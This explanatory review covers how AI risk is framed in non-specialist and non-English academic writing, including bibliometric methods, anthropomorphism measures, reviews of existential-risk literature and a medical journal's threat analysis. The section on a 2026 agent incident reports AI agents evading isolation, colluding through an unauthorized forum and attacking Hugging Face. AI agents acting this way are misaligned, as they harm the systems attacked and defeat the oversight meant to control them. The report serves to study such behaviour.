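# How AI risk is framed in non-specialist and non-English academic literature

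## What risk framing is and how researchers measure it

Scholars in medicine, education, law, theology and philosophy have written extensively about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Few of them build or test AI systems, and many publish in languages other than English. The dangers they describe vary widely. A physician may worry about a patient getting a wrong diagnosis, an education researcher about a student never learning to write, and a theologian about a loss of human dignity. Researchers who compare these writings mainly use two methods. Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications through counts, citations, co-authorship and keywords. Discourse analysis is the systematic study of how wording presents a subject and gives some speakers authority. Neither method can establish whether the writing influenced a law or a university rule.

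### Frames, persons and wrongs

Risk framing is an author's choice of what to present as in danger, what to present as the cause, whom to blame and what response to propose. The idea comes from communication research. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that a writer frames a situation by selecting some aspects of it and making them more salient, meaning easier to notice and remember. Writers can use a frame to define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgment and suggest a remedy. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American news, which presented civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge and American support for the other side as the remedy.

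One sentence about AI can do all four things: "Companies that sell chatbots to students are corrupting honest scholarship, and universities should ban their products." Most sentences do less, and even a whole article may offer a diagnosis without a remedy. Omissions matter too. An article on cheating that never mentions how teachers set their exams has already narrowed the remedies it might recommend.

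Wording can change decisions even when the facts stay the same. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that threatened 600 lives. The first program was chosen by 72 percent of people when it was described as saving 200 lives, but by 22 percent when the same outcome was described as 400 deaths. Entman also warns that a frame in a text may not influence readers, who bring their own ideas. Framing in an academic journal is even less certain to influence lawmakers, who may never have read the journal.

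Non-specialist literature means academic work on AI risk by authors outside machine learning and technical AI safety. It includes a law professor's article on who should pay when a diagnostic program makes an error, but not an engineering team's paper on reducing those errors. The term doesn't imply a lack of expertise, since the professor may know more about liability than anyone who builds such programs.

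Anthropomorphic framing describes an AI system with words for human minds, motives or illnesses, as in "The chatbot lied to the patient to protect itself." Such wording can affect who gets blamed. *Creating certainty where there is none*, a study of AI as a political concept, found that writers ascribe agency to AI while obscuring people's role in developing it. The example sentence, for instance, leaves out the company that released the chatbot. But words like "learning" and "memory" are also ordinary technical terms in computing and may not have this effect, so an analyst has to check whether an author draws any conclusion from them.

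Moralized framing presents a danger as a wrong or a loss of virtue or dignity, rather than as a harm to weigh against benefits. For example, someone might object that letting a machine write a eulogy dishonors the dead, however good the text. Better software would resolve a complaint that machine-written eulogies contain too many mistakes, but it would not resolve this objection.

### Counting and mapping publications

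A bibliometric study begins with a search string, the exact words a researcher enters into a publication database, and the choice of those words determines much of the framing before anyone has read a paper. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched titles, abstracts and keywords for "AI safety" or "safe AI" and worked with 608 documents. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched more broadly. They combined terms for AI and machine learning with any word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", added terms for the stages of a system's life, and kept 383 papers after screening. The most common risk in those papers was noise and outliers in data, a long-standing concern of statisticians. A search for "existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) would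 have produced a very different picture of what worries researchers in the field.

Next, the researcher chooses a database. Scopus and Web of Science are commercial indexes that select the journals they cover, while OpenAlex is a free catalog from the nonprofit OurResearch. Then the researcher cleans the records. Azmi and colleagues removed duplicates and merged variants such as "MIT" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", which a program would otherwise treat as two institutions. They also mapped only keywords that occurred at least five times. Such thresholds keep a map readable but can leave out small literatures. For example, a keyword found only in four theological papers would not appear on their map.

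The central calculation is keyword co-occurrence, which measures how often two keywords appear on the same paper. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 papers, of which 200 have the keyword "ChatGPT", 50 have "plagiarism" and 30 have both. One-fifth of all the papers have "ChatGPT", so if the keywords were unrelated, we would expect one-fifth of the 50 plagiarism papers to have it too, which is 10 papers (200 × 50 / 1,000). The actual number is 30, three times as many.

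VOSviewer, a widely used mapping program, uses nearly the same measure. It divides the number of times two items occur together by the product of their separate totals, as *Global Scientific Research Landscape on Medical Informatics From 2011 to 2020* explains. Here that gives 30 / (200 × 50) = 0.003, and multiplying by the 1,000 papers in the collection gives the ratio of three. The measure is unstable for rare words, which is another reason for thresholds. Two keywords that each occur once, on the same paper, appear together a thousand times as often as chance predicts.

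The program uses these values to draw a map, with strongly linked keywords close together, and to sort the keywords into clusters. People then name the clusters based on their own interpretation, so another reader could choose different names. *AI Safety for Everyone* mapped terms from titles and abstracts and found four clusters. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh interpreted these as the motives for safety research, safe reinforcement learning (training by reward), supervised learning (training on labeled examples), and attacks on neural networks and defenses against them.

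A map of this kind does not show what position each paper takes. The 30 papers in the example might warn that ChatGPT spreads plagiarism, report that it does not, or test software that is supposed to detect it. The map does not measure quality either, since a careful trial and a two-page editorial each count as one paper. It also does not measure influence. Citation counts come closest, but they record attention from other scholars, some of it hostile, and not necessarily from ministries or university senates. Entman similarly criticized studies that add up positive and negative statements, because the totals do not account for which statements a reader would notice.

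### Reading the wording

Discourse analysis captures some of what the counts leave out, but covers far fewer texts. For example, Jakaria's *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation*, published in a Thai political science journal, analyzes 44 academic, policy and media documents from 2019 to 2025, chosen for their influence and credibility and to balance optimistic, critical and regulatory views. The study uses securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998. The theory describes how speakers turn an issue into a security threat and thereby justify exceptional measures against it.

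Jakaria coded the material under three headings: AI as opportunity, as risk, and as an object of control. The risk heading covered biased algorithms, job losses, disinformation, surveillance, autonomous weapons and dystopian stories in the media. The control heading covered audits, legal safeguards, company oversight and international coordination. In the last step, interpretation, Jakaria argues that once writers have labeled AI a threat to social stability, stricter oversight starts to look legitimate, and that the language of control offers a way to reconcile hopes for AI with fears about it.

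The study is more useful as an illustration of the method than for its findings. Its three headings came from the theory, and its sample was balanced in advance across three matching kinds of view, so it could hardly have shown that one of them dominates or that a fourth exists. Much of the results section reports the cited works' findings about AI, with little attention to how those findings are presented. Jakaria concludes that the three discourses shape policy, but the article does not show any scholar's argument leading to a rule.

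*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares manifesto-style texts on AI risk by their visions of the future, their diagnoses of present society, their views of science and technology, and how much power they attribute to people to shape the outcome. It concludes only that such narratives have "the potential" to enter policymaking by narrowing the range of alternatives, and an analysis of wording alone could hardly support a stronger claim.

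### The specialist debate for comparison

Whether physicians or theologians frame AI risk unusually depends on how specialists frame it, and specialists disagree. AI safety research has concentrated on the control of capable systems, deceptive behavior by models, and existential risk, while AI ethics research has concentrated on present harms such as discrimination and on who is accountable for them.

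Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the distance between the AI safety and AI ethics research communities. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, filtered them with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. They then linked coauthors and found that 83.1 percent of the links joined people in the same category. They also found that 16.9 percent of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other within five links, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled at random.

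Some of Roytburg and Miller's results are weaker than they first appear. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the camps, which they take as a sign that the exchange depends on a few brokers. But the figure is still 52.9 percent when the labels are shuffled, so most of that concentration comes from the network as a whole and has little to do with safety or ethics. Also, 51 percent of the authors with at least two papers had matched keywords from both lists. The separation in co-authorship is real, but co-authorship is a poor guide to whose work researchers read.

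In a newer study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score how far 3,536 AI safety and ethics papers engaged with the other field. (Another 19 papers were excluded because their full text was unavailable.) They classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 acknowledged the other field but continued separately, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 attacked the other field. "Disengaged" is a strong word for some of these papers, because the scoring rules give the lowest engagement mark to a technical paper that never mentions the other field, even though that field may not have been relevant to it. The study also found that both fields are concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

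Researchers who study non-specialist writing therefore cannot assume that AI experts all fear the same things. A law review article that cites only safety researchers can describe different dangers from one that cites only ethicists, even when both represent their sources accurately.

Research on existential risk covers many topics besides AI. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) identifies 3,437 documents in OpenAlex that contain "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". It groups them by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when their reference lists overlap. This produced ten relevant clusters, including AI, climate change, pandemics and food security, and the AI cluster had the most papers. Annual output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Authors in the United States and the United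 Kingdom contributed about 60 percent of the output.

The search phrase caused problems in this study too. Some authors use "existential risk" for the effect of an illness on one person's life, and the team had to discard whole clusters on unrelated subjects. Jehn and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no agreed measure of impact, so they use citations and OpenAlex's relevance score instead.

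### What an English-only search leaves out

Most documents in Scopus and Web of Science are in English. *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources* (2020) put the English share at 90 percent in Scopus and 96 percent in a version of Web of Science that omits its index of emerging journals. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) found that Web of Science labels 99.31 percent of the articles and reviews it shares with OpenAlex as English, though limiting the sample to this overlap will understate other languages. *The Journal Coverage of Web of Science and Scopus* (2015) compared both indexes with Ulrich's, a directory of periodicals, and found that English was the only language strongly overrepresented in both indexes and in every field.

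The bias is uneven. According to *Non-English language publications in Citation Indexes* (2019), works in languages other than English make up more than a quarter of the arts and humanities index within Web of Science, but many works in the social sciences and humanities appear in neither database. A bigger catalog such as OpenAlex only partly helps. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) reports gaps for China from 2016 to 2020 and non-English papers mislabeled as English. Searches like the one by Jehn and colleagues also use English phrases, so they would probably miss a Chinese article with no English abstract in any catalog. Studying the Chinese debate requires Chinese databases such as CNKI, the main collection of the country's journals.

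Many reviewers of AI risk also restrict their searches by language. For *AI Risk Management*, published in the journal *Risks*, Bernardelli and Giudici (2025) searched Scopus for "AI risk" or "artificial intelligence risk" in titles and keywords and included only English documents. This left 129 documents, 53 of them from 2024. They acknowledge the possible bias but argue that English is the common language of science and that their set includes authors from China, Germany and Italy. The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because a Chinese scholar who writes in English for an international journal has a different audience from one who writes in Chinese for officials and colleagues at home, and may well choose a different frame.

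Bernardelli and Giudici's subject filter matters as much as their language rule. They kept papers in computer science, engineering, mathematics, business, economics, decision sciences and the social sciences. This left out medicine and the arts and humanities, which include philosophy and theology. The study concludes that the field needs a quantitative framework for managing AI risk, which was a likely result given the subjects it excluded.

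The review *AI Risk: Structuring the Debate* (2026) covers 81 texts, and its first inclusion criterion was that the full text be in English. According to the *Supplementary Materials (AI Risk)*, a text also had to discuss, at least minimally, what "risk" means in relation to AI, so an article that only listed ten prominent dangers did not qualify. This rule is sensible for a conceptual review, but it excludes writing that takes the meaning of the danger for granted, which is where framing influences readers without their noticing.

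The titles of the 81 included texts give some idea of the result. Twelve name the European Union's AI Act or its draft. Three name a country in Asia (South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates), and none names China or any country in Africa or Latin America. Some of the general articles may cover more than their titles suggest. Still, a reader who took these texts for the whole debate might conclude that scholars discuss AI risk mainly as a problem of European regulation. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) also included only English papers in their review of work on existential risk, which covers a different set of 81.

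### Evidence that scholarship reached a rule

A route to policy is the documented way academic work reached a rule. Four kinds of evidence can establish one: citation, committee membership, adopted wording and formal comment. They differ in strength, which can be judged by asking whether the same evidence would exist if the scholar's work had made no difference to the rule.

Adopted wording is the evidence that can best pass this test. If a rare phrase or an unusual definition appears first in an article and later in a statute, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The evidence is much weaker when the phrase is widely used. A scholar and a ministry may both write "human-centered AI" because both took it from the same international declaration, so the analyst has to check dates and look for a shared source.

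Citation in an official document, such as a committee report or the explanatory notes to a bill, shows that someone involved knew of the work or at least wanted to be seen citing it. It is strong evidence of influence when the work is cited to support a particular clause, but weak evidence when the work is one of two hundred in a bibliography, since it may have been added only to make an earlier decision look well supported.

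A seat on a drafting or advisory committee proves that a scholar had access, but it is weak evidence of influence, because scholars on committees can lose arguments and governments sometimes appoint them for their prestige. The evidence is much stronger when minutes or successive drafts tie a change to the scholar's position.

A formal comment, meaning a submission to a public consultation, by itself proves only that a scholar tried to influence the final text. There is good evidence that the scholar succeeded if the draft lacked a provision, the scholar requested it in the comment, and the final text contains it. The evidence is stronger if nobody else requested the same provision.

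Bareis and colleagues recount some examples from the specialist debate. In a September 2023 speech to the European Parliament, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" from a public statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organization in San Francisco. She clearly adopted the wording, but its source was not a journal article and her speech was not a law. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio became chair of a working group for the Commission's code of practice on general-purpose AI. The role gave him a high level of access, but it doesn't show which provisions he changed. The Center for AI Safety also co-drafted SB 1047, a Californian bill on the most advanced models. Drafting a bill is the most direct way to influence the law, but this one never took effect because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed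 it.

Statutes rarely have footnotes, and officials take advice in conversations that leave no record. If a search finds no citation, shared wording, committee seat or comment, researchers can conclude that nobody has shown an influence, but not that there was none.

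## Human-like descriptions of AI in journal articles on existential risk

Journals of philosophy, computer science, and religion and science now publish articles on existential risk from AI. A common complaint is that these articles treat software as a person with a mind and ambitions. In *AI going rogue?*, a review in *AI and Ethics*, Bareis and colleagues searched the literature for the unstated assumptions that make existential risk from AI seem plausible. They concluded that anthropomorphic descriptions of AI are among the most important.

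### The 81 articles

The three authors searched Scopus and Web of Science on September 27, 2024. They combined terms for AI with "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" and "human extinction", and also searched for "rogue AI" and variants of "uncontrollable AI". Scopus returned 159 records and Web of Science 74. The authors removed 45 duplicates, leaving 188 records, and kept 110 after checking the abstracts. On full reading, they dropped another 29 that were not English-language articles mainly about existential risk and AI's role in it. At least two of the three authors read each of the remaining 81 articles, using a shared coding sheet.

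The team asked how the articles define AI and connect it to existential risk, how they handle dates and probabilities, and which economic, material, institutional and social conditions they discuss. It read the articles interpretively, paying special attention to metaphors, exaggerations and subjects that an article avoided.

The results are hard to assess because they contain almost no numbers. Bareis and colleagues attribute one view to "a considerable proportion" of the articles and another to "a small number". Readers cannot tell whether 15 or 50 of the 81 articles describe AI as conscious, or how often two people who read the same article agreed about it. The team did publish *Full list of literature corpus* (2025), so other researchers could count how many articles express each view.

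### Rivals, minds and calculated dates

Many of the articles present AI as humanity's competitor. They cite the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and victories over human champions in chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Bareis and colleagues object that winning a game with fixed rules does not show general ability, and that such contests cast the machine as an opponent. They even see a threat in the name of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions from many fields, because it suggests humanity loses once AI passes.

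Critics of human-like descriptions also object to definitions based on ability. The philosopher Leonard Dung, for example, writes that a dangerous system would presumably have to surpass humans in some strategically important areas, such as planning, persuasion or hacking. This comparison with humans is fairly innocent, because security experts can test whether a program hacks better than people do without deciding whether it has a mind.

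The criticism is more serious for articles that do discuss machine minds. Beltramini defines an intelligent machine as a sentient one. Saavedra-Rivano says the short term ends and the long term begins when AI becomes self-conscious, but grants that people dispute whether this is possible. Arvan discusses artificial moral agents with consciousness and free will. According to Bareis and colleagues, such authors often switch at this point from AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, without defining the term well. Bareis and colleagues also accuse these authors of taking for granted functionalism, the theory that a mind consists in what a system does, whatever it is made of. Philosophers have argued about this theory for decades.

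Their summary of Harvey (2024), *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, looks wrong. They write that Harvey expects AI to develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. But Harvey states in the abstract that AI research has overwhelmingly produced tools with no agency or motivations of their own, and suggests blaming the risks entirely on human users, since "the robots could not care less". The abstract reads more like an attack on anthropomorphism than an example of it. The article does contrast such tools with approaches inspired by living things, which may explain the confusion.

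A few philosophers deliberately treat AI as a possible person. In a 2024 article in the corpus, Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that humanoid robots could succeed humanity and preserve what is valuable about it, perhaps with an algorithm choosing which human characteristics to pass on. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli asks who "us" refers to in the warning that AI may kill us all, and why the word could not include superintelligent AI systems. These philosophers openly defend their ideas, which a reader may find far-fetched, unlike an author who writes that a model "wants" something and never examines the word.

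Dates and probabilities are also common in the corpus. Several articles cite a 2018 survey in which experts on average gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2061. Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Turchin puts the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5 percent. According to the review's summary, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini speculate that AI agents built on language models could reduce the likelihood of catastrophe to about 0.05 percent. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make guesses seem objective and make the people who offer them look like experts.

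That is a fair warning about any figure whose derivation is unclear. But unlike a word such as "plausible", a number shows how far two authors disagree, and a forecast with a date can be proved wrong. Formal notation can also be used without measuring anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents an existential catastrophe with separate entries for biological survival, civilization's capacity and people's meaningful agency, and warns that the result does not measure severity numerically.

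The corpus also contains critics. Hyde calls it "utter folly" to think we have obligations about what happens a million years from now. Thorstad argues that AI cannot keep improving itself at an accelerating rate, because research becomes less productive and chipmakers run into physical limits. Thorstad wrote before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026. That progress makes an early slowdown look less likely, but it does not refute the claim that growth must eventually meet limits.

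Thorstad's attention to chips is unusual. The review's clearest result, from the third question, is that almost none of the articles discuss the chips, data centers, money or political decisions that AI development depends on. One exception is Leggett, who compares runaway AI to corporate capitalism and argues that companies have already built a machine that manipulates people in pursuit of profit.

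Leaving out people's decisions to build AI affects who gets the blame. Describing AI as growing more capable, as a child grows taller, suggests that nobody decided to build it and nobody could have decided otherwise. The omission is most damaging in articles that predict when powerful AI will arrive, since that depends heavily on how much companies spend on computing. It matters less in an article on, for example, whether anyone could in principle contain a superintelligent system.

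### Weaknesses of the review

Bareis and colleagues included only indexed, peer-reviewed work because blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, and they wanted to judge it at its most rigorous. But this excluded preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before or instead of journal publication. Machine learning researchers usually publish their experiments first as preprints, including most of the evidence on how AI agents behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites preprints on how to authorize AI agents and how to analyze incidents that involve them. The other recent review of 81 texts on AI risk also preferred reviewed work, but its *Supplementary Materials (AI Risk)* list one exception, a highly cited preprint by Shevlane and others on testing models for extreme risks.

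The exclusion also affected the finding about social conditions. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) was available as a preprint eight months before the search and was later published in *Philosophical Studies*. It contrasts a sudden, decisive catastrophe with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken a society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Bareis and colleagues found this kind of attention to society missing, but they do not cite the paper.

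They describe "existential" and "going rogue" as dramatic language designed to grab attention, but they found the articles by searching for "existential risk" and "rogue AI", so the articles were bound to contain such words. "Existential risk" is also an established technical term, and an author who uses it may not intend to be dramatic.

Bareis and colleagues use loaded language themselves. They call some authors' confidence "quasi-messianic" and refer to Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, two philosophers who shaped the field, as "controversial academics". They define longtermism as the view that all possible future people are more valuable than those now alive. Longtermists would more likely say that improving the far future is a moral priority because so many people may live in it. The conclusion labels the feared futures "wishful worries" and says they are not plausible trajectories that policymakers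 must prioritize. But a survey of weak arguments cannot establish this, because a claim can be true even when people argue for it badly.

It is also unclear whose writing they reviewed. They describe the authors as mostly computer scientists and engineers, with some analytic philosophers, but give no breakdown. Many of the articles they cite as examples appeared in *Synthese*, *Inquiry*, *Philosophical Studies*, *Bioethics* and similar journals. Alongside the peer-reviewed articles, they discuss an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky and a published debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, both from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded.

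Bareis and colleagues write that the ties between Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped bring the existential-risk agenda to the center of American policymaking. They cite no evidence for this, and Andreessen is an odd choice, since his investment firm published an essay in 2023 titled "AI Will Save the World". The review's own link to a government is documented, since the record of its preprint, *AI Going Rogue?* (2025), lists a grant from Germany's federal research ministry for a project whose title translates as "Uncontrollable artificial intelligence: an existential risk?" The grant shows that the ministry wanted the question studied, but not that the answer affected any rule.

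### Goals without consciousness

Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace the worry about machines taking control to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and the mathematician Alan Turing in 1951. *AI Survival Stories* (2025) reduces the modern argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to explain which premise is false. For example, the first is false if nobody manages to build such systems, and the second is false if people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

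A longer version, popular among philosophers, gives the intermediate steps. People will be able to build powerful systems that make and carry out plans, and they will have strong incentives to do so. It will be much harder to build systems that want what their makers intend than systems that only seem to. Some of the flawed systems will seek power over people, and this will scale up until humanity has lost all control, which will be an existential catastrophe.

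None of these steps mentions consciousness or feelings. I used the word "want" in one of them, but there it can describe a pattern of behavior. A chess program wants to win in the sense that it picks moves that lead to winning and finds another plan if its opponent blocks the first. We can predict that it will protect its queen without believing that it enjoys chess. The argument for power-seeking works the same way. Money, computing power and continued operation are useful for nearly any goal, so a good enough planner will tend to acquire them, just as the chess program tends to capture pieces without caring about them.

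It is harder to say whether today's language models have goals even in this thin sense. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* points out that the classic arguments predate large language models, and that models trained to imitate human text often do not behave as those arguments predict. People who work on existential risk also admit to gaps in the field. *Solving the Right Problem*, a review in progress by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, starts from the complaint that the field has no consolidated overview of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe.

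Some technical researchers think their own colleagues are too quick to see intentions in AI systems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that even experts use words that assume the understanding or agency they are supposed to be investigating. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, repeats some of the errors of method made in the 1960s and 1970s by researchers trying to teach apes language. It does not call scheming impossible or unlikely in future models, and it credits part of the research with good practice.

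Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, raise two objections to studies of deception by language models. Researchers may read an intention to deceive into a false statement, and may treat behavior in one situation as a lasting trait of the model. Ibrahim and Cheng prefer to think of the model as playing a role, an idea they take from Murray Shanahan and others. This would direct attention to the training data and later training that made the role likely.

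Both are good objections, and experiments can address them. If a model gives false answers only when a prompt hints at a villain, the role explains its behavior better than a goal does. If it keeps working toward the same result after researchers reword the task and block its first method, describing it as having a goal helps predict what it will do next. But role-play can still be dangerous, because a model that is only playing a hacker can break into real computers if it has access to a real network.

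### The agent incident of 2026

As late as November 30, 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) criticized the argument for existential risk as speculative. El Louadi, who works at a management institute in Tunis, examined the chain of events from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment, and found that nobody had yet observed any of the phenomena it requires.

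In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. Three investigators from the evaluation group METR and its partner Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' actions, according to beSpacific's repost of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated through an unauthorized forum, and about 700 of them joined the attack. FIE UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language summary from an Argentine engineering faculty, gives the same figures.

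After this incident, loss of control over AI agents is no longer pure speculation. The incident supports the early steps of the existential-risk argument, in which systems pursue results that their developers did not authorize. It is much weaker evidence for the later steps, because a break-in lasting days is very different from a permanent loss of human control. It also shows why investigators find it hard to avoid the vocabulary of goals. The Decoder reported that METR wants inquiries into such cases to establish which "motives" (METR's quotation marks) drove the misbehavior and how training produced them.

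### Measuring human-like wording

The review by Bareis and colleagues relied on readers' judgment. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, tried to measure anthropomorphism automatically. Their method uses a masked language model, a program that has learned to guess missing words. It takes a sentence such as "The system decided to reject the job", removes "the system", and calculates how probable each pronoun is in the gap. It then adds up the probabilities of human pronouns such as "he" and "she", adds up those of non-human pronouns such as "it", and takes the natural logarithm of their ratio:

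A = ln (P(human) / P(non-human))

If the human pronouns have a total probability of 0.6 and the non-human ones 0.2, the ratio is 3 and the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. Equal probabilities give a score of 0, and a negative score means "it" fits better. A text's score is the average over all its sentences that mention the system.

To check the method, two of the researchers labeled 400 sentences by hand without seeing the scores. They were significantly more likely to have judged a sentence anthropomorphic if its score was above average. Most technical writing of the period described systems as things. In the randomly chosen part of the sample, the average score was −3.28, which means that "it" was about 27 times as probable as "he" or "she".

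Cheng and colleagues applied the score to 601,964 abstracts in computer science and statistics from May 2007 to September 2023, and to 55,185 abstracts in computational linguistics. Average scores rose over time in both collections. Papers that mentioned language models scored higher than the rest, and among the ten largest fields, the language field scored highest. The team also scored 13,719 news headlines about papers in the first collection. The headlines scored higher than the abstracts, but their scores did not rise significantly over time.

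The score has some obvious limitations. One high-scoring example is a news sentence that rejects anthropomorphism, stating that large language models "don't actually think". Sentences with the technical term "learn" also tend to score high. The method depends on the English distinction between "he" for people and "it" for things, so researchers would have to adapt the method before they could study, for example, the Chinese literature.

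Ibrahim and Cheng applied a simpler version of the measure to more recent papers, counting an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above 0. Across 158,847 computer science papers that mentioned a system, network or model, the share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34 percent in January 2023 to 40 percent in December 2024. Among papers on large language models, it rose from just over 40 percent to 48 percent. In computational linguistics, the share had risen from 5 percent in 2007 to 11 percent in 2022, and papers on interpretability, ethics and dialogue systems had the highest rates.

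The increases are more reliable than the percentages themselves. A jump from 11 percent in one collection to 34 percent in the other, only a month later, is too large to be a real change in how researchers write, especially as the earlier study found language research to be the most anthropomorphic field. The two collections probably differ in ways that affect the count. An abstract is also counted if just one sentence qualifies, so longer abstracts are more likely to be counted.

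Ibrahim and Cheng do not want researchers to give up human comparisons. They credit these comparisons with useful techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user tells a model to reason step by step. But they are concerned about the assumptions that human terms can carry, such as "hallucination", a word borrowed from psychiatry to describe a model's false statements.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) takes a newer approach, using a language model to judge the wording directly. The judge is told to flag phrases that give AI human capacities ("the AI thinks") or present it as acting independently ("AI creates content"). It must not flag denials such as "AI does not understand language", which removes one of AnthroScore's problems. But it does flag "The model answers the question", and recommends wording like "AI is used to create content"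 as less anthropomorphic. That advice works when a person is using the AI, but it would be misleading for the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody was using the agents to carry it out.

### Comparing specialists with non-specialists

None of these studies shows that non-specialists anthropomorphize AI more than specialists do. Bareis and colleagues had no comparison group of technical papers. Cheng and colleagues found more human-like wording in news headlines than in abstracts, but journalists write headlines to attract readers, and such headlines have little in common with a philosopher's article in *Synthese*. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) applies AnthroScore to public discussion of language models in health. That discussion is closer to non-specialist writing, but the study does not analyze academic articles separately.

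The figures do show that specialists often use human-like wording, and did so more often as language models spread. The rate is also high in papers on ethics, so attention to ethical questions evidently does not prevent such wording. This fits poorly with the view of Bareis and colleagues that the existential-risk literature is narrow partly because it lacks input from the humanities and social sciences.

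The two groups may well anthropomorphize differently. A computer scientist who writes that a model "struggles" with long documents usually means that its error rate goes up, and could say that instead. Saavedra-Rivano's use of self-consciousness as the dividing line between two eras can't be reworded this way, because the argument depends on the machine having a mind. AnthroScore could easily rate the computer scientist's sentence as more human-like than Saavedra-Rivano's. A fair comparison would match the 81 articles on the published list with technical papers on the same subject from the same years, and have readers record whether each author's conclusion would still hold if every human-like word were replaced with a description of behavior.

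## Medical journals on AI as a threat to health and survival

Most medical articles about AI assess whether a program gives doctors and patients correct answers. But in *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, published in *BMJ Global Health*, Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) argued that AI could damage the health of whole populations and might even end humanity.

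According to The Star's *Health experts ‘must raise alarm on AI threats’* (2023), the group's leaders were David McCoy, who worked at the United Nations University in Kuala Lumpur, and Frederik Federspiel of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. Of their three coauthors, Ruth Mitchell was board chair and Carlos Umaña was co-president of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), which campaigns against nuclear weapons.

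### The threats and the proposed moratorium

Three of the article's four threats involve people misusing narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks. The first is manipulation and surveillance. According to BMJ Group's press release *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, the article holds AI partly responsible for subverting elections in Kenya, the United States and France. It predicts that convincing fakes will weaken trust and stir up conflict, with effects on public health. It also reports that at least 75 countries besides China are expanding AI surveillance. The election examples are the weakest part of this argument, because a campaign can use AI to target voters without changing how anyone votes.

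The paper also warns that lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and attack people without human supervision, would be cheap to mass-produce and could kill "at an industrial scale". It cites estimates that AI will eliminate tens to hundreds of millions of jobs within a decade. Common Dreams quotes the paper's passage linking unemployment to harmful drinking, drug use, excess weight and depression. That link is real, but illness also causes people to lose their jobs, so the association alone overstates what unemployment does to health. The harm would also depend on whether people who lost their jobs lost their incomes too.

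These arguments trace illness to social conditions such as income, work and political freedom, which is an ordinary method in public health. A doctor can make such arguments without knowing how machine learning works. The method is less helpful with the fourth threat, self-improving AGI, because nobody has health data about it. According to the paper, such machines could harm or subjugate people "whether deliberately or not", and connecting them to vehicles, robots and weapons would be a momentous step. The wording leaves open whether a machine can have intentions, so the argument does not depend on treating AI as a person.

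The paper blames people and institutions, demanding accountability from the "military–corporate industrial complex" behind AI and from social media companies that enable misinformation. This makes it an exception to Bareis and colleagues' complaint that articles on existential risk almost never discuss money and political decisions. It moralizes only lightly, calling AI weapons dehumanizing but mostly describing harms that good policy could prevent.

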